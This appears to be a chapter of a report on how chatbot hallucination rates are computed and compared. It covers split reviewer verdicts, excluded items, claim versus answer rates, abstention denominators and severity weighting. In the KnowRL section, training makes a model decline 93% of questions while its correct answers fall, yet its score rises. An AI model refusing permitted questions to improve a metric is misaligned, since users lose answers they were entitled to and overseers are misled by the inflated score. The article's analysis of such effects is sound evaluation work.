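Publishing both corrected rates, 18% and 13%, makes sense if neither the medical experts nor the fact-checkers are simply wrong. Some researchers go further and argue that certain claims have no single right verdict, so an evaluator who makes reviewers settle on one loses part of what they found.

Suppose the museum chatbot tells a visitor that the museum is "a short walk" from the station, and the walk takes 20 minutes. Three of five reviewers pass the claim and two fail it. All five know how long the walk takes, so more research wouldn't settle the matter. A majority vote records the claim as sound, just like the claim about the museum's opening year, which all five passed. Reviewers can also disagree because the evidence is mixed. If two good trials found that a medicine relieves a symptom and two found that it doesn't, competent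 reviewers may differ over a chatbot's claim that it works.

### Human label variation

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses "human label variation" to mean plausible variation in the labels people give. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the different views can't all hold, and she treats slips of attention separately, as errors. She cites Aroyo and Welty (2015), who wrote of a range of reasonable interpretations, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), who found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. Their task was judging whether one text follows from another, which is close to what a reviewer decides under source support.

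Plank accepts single labels for plain facts, such as the capital of Italy, but people may disagree on whether a comment is toxic. Many claims in chatbots' answers are about birth years or prizes, so her argument for reporting disagreement applies to only some of the claims counted in a hallucination rate.

For the rest, she criticises both usual remedies because a majority vote allows only one label even when several are plausible, and removing low-agreement items wastes data. She also notes that most papers on learning from varied labels still test their methods against a single label per item.

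### Split verdicts in AmbiFC

AmbiFC is a fact-checking dataset that includes split verdicts. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, described an earlier version based on the same data collection. They paid crowd workers to rewrite yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine as statements, which produced almost 11,000 claims. One was that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. According to Wikipedia, the difference is that the sweet kind contains sweet basil. A reader could take that as refuting the claim or decide that a little basil makes no real difference.

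Other workers read the relevant Wikipedia article one section at a time and decided, without using outside knowledge, whether each section supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral. Two people labelled every section, and three more labelled any section with evidence for or against the claim. The workers agreed completely on 63,201 sections. Thorne and colleagues counted 20,366 disagreements between "supported" and "neutral", 10,778 between "refuted" and "neutral", and 6,248 between "supported" and "refuted". Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.36 overall and 0.52 for the articles' introductions.

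The number of these disagreements that would affect a hallucination rate depends on the criterion. If any claim the source doesn't support counts as a hallucination, 71% would affect it. The rest are between "refuted" and "neutral", and the claim fails under either label. If only refuted claims count, 46% would affect it.

For 15% of claims, one section of the article supported the claim and another refuted it. This happened when the answer depended on place or time. For example, a legal drinking age of 18 is right for the United Kingdom but wrong for the United States. Such conflicts should be rarer in chatbot evaluations if reviewers see the user's question, which often specifies the country or date.

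In the 2021 version of AmbiFC, Thorne and colleagues resolved the disagreements with MACE, a statistical model similar to Dawid–Skene, and dropped the 5% of annotations with the least certain labels. The final version keeps the split verdicts that this procedure had removed or overruled.

### Alternatives to a single label

The fullest alternative is to publish the distribution of verdicts for each claim. The claim about the short walk would then have a score of 0.4, because two of five reviewers failed it. An evaluator can also compare an automated judge with this distribution, using a measure called cross-entropy, in which lower is better:

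cross-entropy = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Here q is the share of reviewers who failed the claim, and p is the judge's probability that the claim is a hallucination. When q = 0.4, a judge that gives p = 0.4 scores 0.67, and one that gives p = 0.01 scores 1.85 (lower is better). The second judge would get a nearly perfect score if it were measured against the majority label, "sound".

Averaging q, the share of reviewers who fail a claim, over all claims gives a single rate but hides the disagreement again. If ten reviewers label the same 1,000 claims, the average is 10% whether all ten fail the same 100 claims or exactly one reviewer fails each claim.

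A simpler option is a third category, "disputed", for claims on which reviewers differ. This is separate from "unverifiable", since reviewers can all agree that there is no evidence. The drawback is that the category grows with the number of reviewers. If one in ten reviewers would fail a claim, two reviewers will split on it 18% of the time and eight reviewers 57% of the time. An evaluator can limit this effect by calling a claim disputed only when, say, at least a quarter of the reviewers dissent.

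The third option is to publish two rates:

lower rate = claims that every reviewer fails ÷ all claims

upper rate = claims that at least one reviewer fails ÷ all claims

### A range for the medical answers

For the 1,741 medical passages that at least two of Cecil and Freedman's first-pass reviewers labelled, the six unanimous fails and 402 splits give these rates:

lower rate = 6 ÷ 1,741 ≈ 0.3%

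upper rate = (6 + 402) ÷ 1,741 ≈ 23.4%

The average reviewer's rate, about 8%, lies between the two. Someone who saw only the 8% would not know that the reviewers hardly ever all agreed that a passage was wrong. Unlike a confidence interval, the range would not narrow much with more labelled passages, and adding reviewers can only widen it.

The true rate could be higher than even the upper figure of 23.4%, because a passage counts as sound in both rates if every reviewer missed the same error. First-pass reviewers had flagged 410 of the 834 passages that went to adjudication, but the medical experts confirmed errors in 692, so first-pass reviewers had missed at least 282 of those. On the fact-checkers' verdicts, the minimum is 186. Among all passages with claims, the adjudicated error rates were 28% and 32%, both above 23.4%.

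Counting the GPT-5 judge as another reviewer would raise the upper rate to at least 37% of the 2,161 passages with claims. That is higher than both adjudicated shares, but it isn't a guaranteed upper limit, because the reviewers and the judge may all have missed errors that GPT-4.1 inserted in another 35 passages.

### Dropping the hard cases

Evaluators sometimes avoid reporting disagreement by excluding the claims or answers that cause it. If an evaluator drops d of n items and fails f of the rest, the published rate is f ÷ (n − d). As with unverifiable claims, the rate for the full set could be anywhere from f ÷ n to (f + d) ÷ n.

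When few items are ambiguous, the effect is small. *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that uses a model's internal signals to estimate whether its answer is wrong. Three people labelled 300 answers, and the majority verdict counted. Tong and colleagues excluded 16 answers marked as ambiguous. Their figures imply that 133 of the other 284, or 46.8%, were wrong. Counting the 16 as all correct or all wrong gives a range of 44.3% to 49.7% for the full 300. This is not a natural error rate, because they had balanced the sample between answers that an automated judge had passed and failed. The exclusion also hides uncertainty about how often that judge agreed with the human labels. It agreed on 94% of the 284 answers, but the figure for all 300 could be as low as 89%.

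In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) had GPT-5 mini label 2,000 answers from TruthfulQA, then recheck only the ones it had judged wrong, this time relying on its own knowledge. They discarded the 147 answers it now considered correct, which lowered the share judged wrong from 55.0% to 51.4%. Relabelling those answers as correct would have lowered it to 47.6%.

Removing doubtful labels is reasonable when training a hallucination detector, which was the aim here, but riskier when comparing models. Fujikawa and Sato used the same recheck on answers to SQuAD questions, which are about particular Wikipedia passages. Three models each gave 5,500 test answers without seeing the passages.

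| Model | Answers discarded | Rate for answers kept | Lowest rate for all answers | Highest rate for all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,020 | 66.0% | 53.8% | 72.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,226 | 57.3% | 44.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,386 | 44.4% | 33.2% | 58.4% |

The last column is also the rate from GPT-5 mini's first verdicts, since GPT-5 mini had initially failed every discarded answer. On those verdicts, the largest model's rate was 14 points below the smallest model's. Discarding answers widened the gap to 22 points because it removed more failed answers from the largest model than from any other. The models rank in the same order in every column, but their ranges overlap, so the discarded answers could in principle reverse that order.

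Both verdicts in each split came from the same automated judge, so the splits don't show that people would have disagreed. Some may come from questions that make little sense without their passage. On TriviaQA, whose questions make sense without a passage, the recheck removed only about 3% of the answers.

### Carelessness and the need for one figure

A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know which one makes fewer errors, and a regulator enforcing a limit on errors needs to know whether a product meets it. If the limit is 5%, the regulator can't tell from a range of 0.3% to 23.4% whether the product complies. A developer could also quote only the low end of the range, and a critic only the high end.

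Critics can also say that many verdicts split because one reviewer noticed an error and another overlooked it, not because the passage was ambiguous. The medical data support them. The medical experts confirmed an error in all but 142 of the 834 adjudicated passages. Even if all 142 were among the 402 that had split the first-pass reviewers, the experts still confirmed an error in 260 of the 402, or 65%. The equivalent minimum for the fact-checkers is 164, or 41%. Calling those passages "disputed" would present missed errors as differences of opinion. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their design can't distinguish true disagreement from mistakes, such as those due to fatigue or a click on the wrong button.

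In AmbiFC, however, worker error at the measured rate can't explain all the disagreement. Thorne and colleagues checked some of the workers' labels by hand. They accepted 12,137 tasks and offered corrections for another 400 in which workers had not followed the guidelines, an error rate of 3.2% that excludes differences of opinion. If five workers each made mistakes on 3.2% of sections, independently of one another, at least one of them would be wrong on about 15%. The workers disagreed on between 24% and 37% of sections, depending on how much the three counts of disagreement overlap. They may have overlooked more than the checks found, though, because the same team decided what counted as a mistake and the workers spent a median of only 23 seconds on each paragraph.

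Supporters of reporting disagreement can accept that carelessness should not count as variation. Plank herself describes separating errors from real variation as an important challenge. One practical approach is to let reviewers see each other's reasons and evidence and correct their oversights, then report as disputed only the claims on which they still differ. For the medical answers, this would probably raise the lower rate a great deal, but it would not remove the range, which still runs from 58% to 91% for the disputed passages that two fact-checkers adjudicated.

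A regulator that needs a single figure can choose in advance a rule for combining reviewers' verdicts. For drug doses, it might apply the limit to the upper rate, so that any one reviewer's objection counts against the product. For opening hours, a majority vote may be enough. Plank recommends publishing each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the data. This would also let a hospital apply a stricter rule than the developer's.

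## Whether separate rates can be combined into one figure

A hospital choosing among 20 chatbots can't study a dozen rates for each, so a single rate makes comparison easier. It also lets customers follow progress, provided the developer reports it the same way for every model. And it leaves less room for cherry-picking, since a company that publishes 12 rates can advertise the best one.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, makes a similar case for shared tests. Nearly all leading developers report results on the same few capability tests, so outsiders can compare models, check results and track progress. But most entries in the Index's table for safety, fairness and factuality tests are empty.

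Hallucination rates can be tracked over time only if the measurement stays the same. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a version from later that day gave 2% and 9.4%, and that by the next evening the figures were back at 4.2% and 12.2%. The implied improvement rose from 66% to 79%, then returned to 66%.

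OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. A few points is most of a 4.2% rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card, the technical document published with the model, did not give the number of test items. The 95% confidence interval around 4.2% would be about ±2.8 points with 200 items and ±0.6 with 5,000.

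### Claims and answers

In the invented example, 100 answers contained 1,000 claims, of which 20 were false and 120 were unsupported by the source. Suppose the 20 false claims fall in 15 answers and the 120 unsupported claims in 60.

| Criterion (invented data) | Share of claims | Share of answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| False claims only | 2% | 15% |
| All unsupported claims | 12% | 60% |

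For the same set of answers, one evaluator could report that 2% of claims are false and another that 60% of answers contain a false claim, and both could be correct. The average, 31%, would measure neither rate. An editor who plans to correct every mistake needs the claim rate to estimate the work. A patient who reads one answer and acts on it has more use for the answer rate.

If every claim has the same chance p of being a hallucination, and the n claims in an answer are independent of one another, the two rates have a simple relation:

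share of answers with at least one hallucination = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n claims are sound. For the ten-claim answers in the example, the formula gives the 18% and 72% mentioned earlier for randomly distributed errors. Longer answers are more likely to contain a hallucination. At a claim rate of 2%, the chance is 10% for an answer with five claims and 64% for one with 50.

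The example's answer rates of 15% and 60% are below the formula's 18% and 72% because some answers contain several bad claims. This is common in practice. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, school and employer wrong in the same answer.

Clustering of this kind also widens the confidence interval for the claim rate. If each answer has m claims, the variance grows by this factor:

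1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two claims from the same answer. Treating the 1,000 claims as independent gives 2% ± 0.9 points. If ten of the 15 answers have one false claim and five have two, ρ is only about 0.04 and the interval barely changes. But if all 20 false claims came from two answers that were wrong throughout, ρ would be 1. The variance would be ten times as large and the interval about three times as wide, because the evaluator would really have 100 independent observations. Checking more claims per answer would not help then, but collecting more answers would.

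### Developers' rates for both units

OpenAI published both kinds of rate with GPT-5. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers four models with web access and gives the share of incorrect claims, the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim, and the average number of correct claims per response. The last column of the table uses those averages to estimate how many responses would contain any incorrect claim if errors were independent.

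| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Responses with any incorrect claim, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 29% |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 66% |

The response rates are far below the rough estimates in the last column, partly because they leave out minor errors and perhaps also because errors cluster. The chart doesn't show how much each factor contributes. The ranking also depends on the unit, since o3 has a slightly lower claim rate than GPT-4o but a higher response rate. o3's responses contain more claims on average, and its estimate is also higher than GPT-4o's.

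An automated judge with web access gave these verdicts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people independently assessed claims the judge had extracted and agreed with it on 75%. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, since first-pass reviewers in the medical study missed most errors. But a single agreement figure doesn't give the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't use it to correct the rates. Disagreement on a quarter of claims is also hard to reconcile with claim-level rates of 5% to 13%, unless the checked sample contained many more flagged claims than usual.

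Figures for later models come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, as reported by the website Aigazine. An AI judge with web access also graded these models' responses.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5's claim rate is about a quarter of the rate in the earlier chart, but its response rate is about 50% higher. A change in the model is unlikely to have moved the two rates in opposite directions, so the prompts, the judge or the definition of a major error probably changed. Comparing the 4.5% in the earlier chart with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would therefore greatly overstate the progress.

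Aigazine put GPT-5.2's improvement at roughly 30% to 40%. GPT-5.2 cut incorrect claims by 47% and responses with a major error by 34% compared with GPT-5.1. Compared with GPT-5, the cuts were 27% and 21%. Marketing could use any of these four figures, depending on which earlier model and which type of error it chose.

### What to divide by when models abstain

Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Model B gets 85 right and 12 wrong, and declines 3.

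| Measure (invented data) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 20% | 12% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions attempted | 25% | 12% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 50% | 80% |

Model B is better on the first two measures and much worse on the third. The first is the chance that a user who asks one of these questions gets a wrong answer. The third describes what a model does when it doesn't give the right answer, and Model B nearly always gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

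SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Amatya and colleagues reported four measures from it: the share of all questions answered correctly, the share not attempted, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and the harmonic mean of the two accuracy figures. This combined figure is designed so that a model can't score well by answering only the few questions it is likely to get right. It is 67% for Model A and 86% for Model B.

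Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that uses the third denominator. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and drew 6,000 questions on 42 topics from academic and industry sources. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines its hallucination rate as:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

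It also has a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Model A scores 40 and Model B scores 73.

This denominator has the advantage that easy questions can't dilute the rate. If an evaluator removed 40 questions that both models had answered correctly, wrong answers as a share of all questions would rise from 20% to 33% for Model A and from 12% to 20% for Model B. The third measure would stay at 50% and 80%. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis similarly removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between the models. It warned that most net scores had fallen because of the removal, not because the models had got worse.

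However, the rate can look absurd for a very good model. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the last has a hallucination rate of 100%.

In current results, different models lead on different measures. In its strongest setting, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model, and had a net score of 46. It was therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions, which is 69% of those it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which means it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. The choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

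Accuracy and hallucination rate already ranked models differently when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates.

Leaving abstentions out of the comparison can rank a model higher even though it gives more wrong answers. Particle News, summarising a post by OpenAI, reported a test in which a GPT-5 model declined 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. The GPT-5 model therefore got 22% right and o4-mini 24%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI proposed that leaderboards should penalise confident errors and give neutral credit to an appropriate "I don't know".

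### The range of 22% to 94%

One of the most quoted statistics from the 2026 AI Index is that hallucination rates across 26 leading models ranged from 22% to 94%. The figures come from AA-Omniscience, so they are shares of the questions that each model did not answer correctly. To find the share of all questions that a model got wrong, a reader also needs its accuracy:

wrong share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

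The model at 22% is a version of Grok 4.20. If its accuracy were 20%, about 18% of its responses would be wrong, and if its accuracy were 50%, 11% would be. The business site MyBusinessFuture wrote that even the best model gets about one in five responses wrong, which would be true only if the model got almost nothing right.

Stanford HAI added to the confusion in its list of chapter highlights, which puts the 22% to 94% range under the statement that models struggle to tell knowledge from belief, directly before results from a different test, KaBLE. KaBLE tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about what people know or merely believe. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% when the user stated a false belief in the first person. A United Nations University page then attributed the 22% to 94% range to KaBLE. The body of the Stanford chapter describes the two tests separately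 and correctly.

The same chapter reports hallucination rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for the top 15 models on Vectara's summarisation leaderboard. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a rate of 5.3% there, while the closely related DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 82% on AA-Omniscience. Stanford HAI warns that the scales are not directly comparable. Averaging 5% and 82% would be meaningless because the first is a share of all the summaries, while the second is a share of only what remains after excluding everything the model got right.

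Stanford HAI also writes that a lower AA-Omniscience rate implies a model that is more knowledgeable or better at knowing when it is unsure, but only the second follows. If Model A learned the answers to half the questions it gets wrong and half the ones it declines, it would have 80 right, ten wrong and ten declined, and its rate would still be 50%. In the Index's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 has a rate of 61% and the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku has 26%, yet Opus is among the three models with the strongest overall results across subjects.

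### A score that rose as correct answers fell

Results for KnowRL, a method for training models to be more factual, show how excluding refusals from the denominator can affect a rate. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model and the model it was trained from on 500 SimpleQA questions, using the original scoring, which counts only attempted questions. The last two rows are calculated from their counts.

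| Measure | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers, of 500 | 9 | 2 |
| Score (correct ÷ attempted) | 2.00% | 5.71% |
| Wrong answers, of 500 | 440 | 33 |
| Wrong ÷ not answered correctly | 90% | 7% |

The score nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. With only 35 attempted questions left, the 95% interval around 5.71% runs from about 1% to 19%, so the score may not have improved.

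But the trained model gave 33 wrong answers instead of 440, a large improvement for anyone who would have believed them. *KnowRL* (2025) counts the extra refusals on such questions as an improvement and denies that the model is "simply collapsing to conservative refusals". In support, it reports that accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 29.3% to 34.0% for one of its models. The single score of 5.71% doesn't show that a model which was nearly always wrong on SimpleQA now nearly always declines to answer.

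The reward used in training helps to explain the refusals. A correct answer scores 2 points, a refusal scores 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. If the model's probability of being right is p, an attempt scores 3p − 1 on average, which beats refusing only when p is above two-thirds. The starting model was right about 2% of the time on SimpleQA, so refusing almost always had the higher expected score. Amatya and colleagues found that several of their own training runs ended with refusal rates of 97% to 100%, though a run that followed the published recipe stayed near 0.2%.

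Another method, FLAME, had a milder version of the same effect. It raised accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, but accuracy on all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2% because the model declined to answer more often.

### The mix of questions

The hand-labelled answers from Valjakka and colleagues show how far the mix of questions can move a total. The hallucination rate was 72.3% on HotpotQA, 30.3% on TriviaQA and 30.6% on TruthfulQA. The total is an average weighted by each set's share of the questions:

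total = share₁ × rate₁ + share₂ × rate₂ + share₃ × rate₃

| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| one-third | one-third | one-third | 44% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 64% |

The models and their answers are the same in every row. The middle row is close to the original sample, which Valjakka and colleagues did not intend as an estimate of the general hallucination rate. The right mix depends on the questions users ask. HotpotQA should get a heavier weight for a company whose customers mostly ask questions that require combining several facts than for a pub-quiz app.

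A model that hallucinates less on both easy and hard questions can still have the higher total rate if it gets more hard questions. Suppose Model C hallucinates in 5% of its answers to easy questions and 30% of its answers to hard ones, while Model D does so in 6% and 35%. If hard questions make up 60% of Model C's traffic and 20% of Model D's, their total rates are 20% and about 12%. Comparing rates measured on each product's own traffic is therefore risky, since people tend to bring their hardest questions to the model they trust most. Reweighting both models' rates to the same mix of easy and hard questions removes the problem.

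The mix also affects claimed improvements. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a site that collects public claims and their sources, records OpenAI's claims that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. If the older model wrote the flagged answers, a new model that was no better would still look like an improvement, because it would avoid some of those errors by chance.

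### Tests built from hard questions

Evaluators often choose hard questions on purpose, because a test on which every model succeeds can't tell them apart. The resulting rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this for its main safety benchmarks, which were built around cases that earlier models had handled poorly. It warns that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." The same limitation applies to hallucination tests made in this way.

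If the evaluator knows each question's chance of selection, inverse-probability weighting can correct the bias from sampling some questions more heavily than others. Each answer gets a weight of 1 divided by that chance, so it also represents similar questions that the evaluator left out.

| Type of question (invented data) | Received | Checked | Chance of selection | Hallucinated | Weighted count |
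|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 90 | 90 ÷ 0.30 = 300 |
| Easy | 9,000 | 180 | 0.02 | 9 | 9 ÷ 0.02 = 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 480 | | 99 | 750 |

The unweighted rate is 99 ÷ 480, or 20.6%. The weighted rate is 750 ÷ 10,000, or 7.5%, and more than half of the estimated hallucinations come from easy questions.

This method makes the combined rate less precise. Each hallucinated easy answer stands for 50, so one more would raise the rate by half a percentage point. The 95% interval is about ±2.9 points, compared with ±2.4 for 480 questions drawn purely at random. However, the method gives the evaluator 99 hallucinations to study instead of about 36.

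Weighting fails if some questions had no chance of selection. For example, if a benchmark's makers discard every question that models answer well, weighting the remaining questions can't account for the discarded ones. The makers of public benchmarks often write or collect questions without a list of real traffic, so there are no selection probabilities from which to calculate weights. A developer with its own logs is in a better position to calculate them, as long as it records how it sampled the logs.

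### Wrong dates and wrong doses

All the rates so far give every hallucination the same weight. Suppose two medical chatbots each make 1,000 claims, and the errors are either wrong publication dates for studies or wrong doses.

| Chatbot (invented data) | Wrong dates | Wrong doses | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 40 | 1 | 4.1% |
| F | 10 | 3 | 1.3% |

Chatbot F has less than a third of E's hallucination rate but three times as many errors that could injure someone. A severity-weighted rate would count each wrong dose as several wrong dates. If a dose counts as ten dates, E scores 50 and F scores 40, so F still looks safer. If it counts as 20, E scores 60 and F scores 70. The two scores are equal at 15, and no statistical method can establish whether a wrong dose is more or less than 15 times as bad as a wrong date. Doctors and patients have to judge that, and the judgement would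 differ for a chatbot that compiles bibliographies.

Evaluators can use a severity cut-off instead of choosing an exact weight for each kind of error. OpenAI counts only major errors in its response rates, and the EBU and BBC counted significant issues separately in their news study. Artificial Analysis applies a harsher rule in Harvey LAB-AA, another of its tests, which gives AI agents 120 legal tasks. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

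But someone still has to decide what is major or material, and the same kind of mistake can be serious in one answer and trivial in another. A wrong date in a lawyer's biography hardly matters, while a wrong date for an accident could make a client miss the deadline to sue. A cut-off also treats an answer with one dangerous error the same as an answer with five.

A total also hides differences in kind between errors that are equally serious. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied research papers written by AI agents, using a benchmark on which only 21 of 135 submissions had passed an integrity check. The study labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, although commentators tend to call such integrity failures fabrication.

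A developer who knew only the overall rate, and not how many of the errors were invented numbers and how many were misattributed ones, might build the wrong check. A program that checks whether a number appears anywhere in the files would catch an invented number, but in this study it would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones.

### Weights in a combined index

Some organisations combine the separate measures anyway, with fixed weights. According to Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which ranks models by general ability, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate". If the latter is 100% minus the hallucination rate, Models A and B from the abstention example would earn these points:

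Model A: 0.10 × 60 + 0.05 × 50 = 8.5

Model B: 0.10 × 85 + 0.05 × 20 = 9.5

Model B scores higher despite its higher hallucination rate. Swapping the two weights would put Model A ahead, 8.0 to 6.25. Giving accuracy twice the weight is reasonable in an index of general ability, but a hospital that would rather have no answer than a wrong one might want the opposite. The hospital could work out its own ranking from the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, but not from the index alone.
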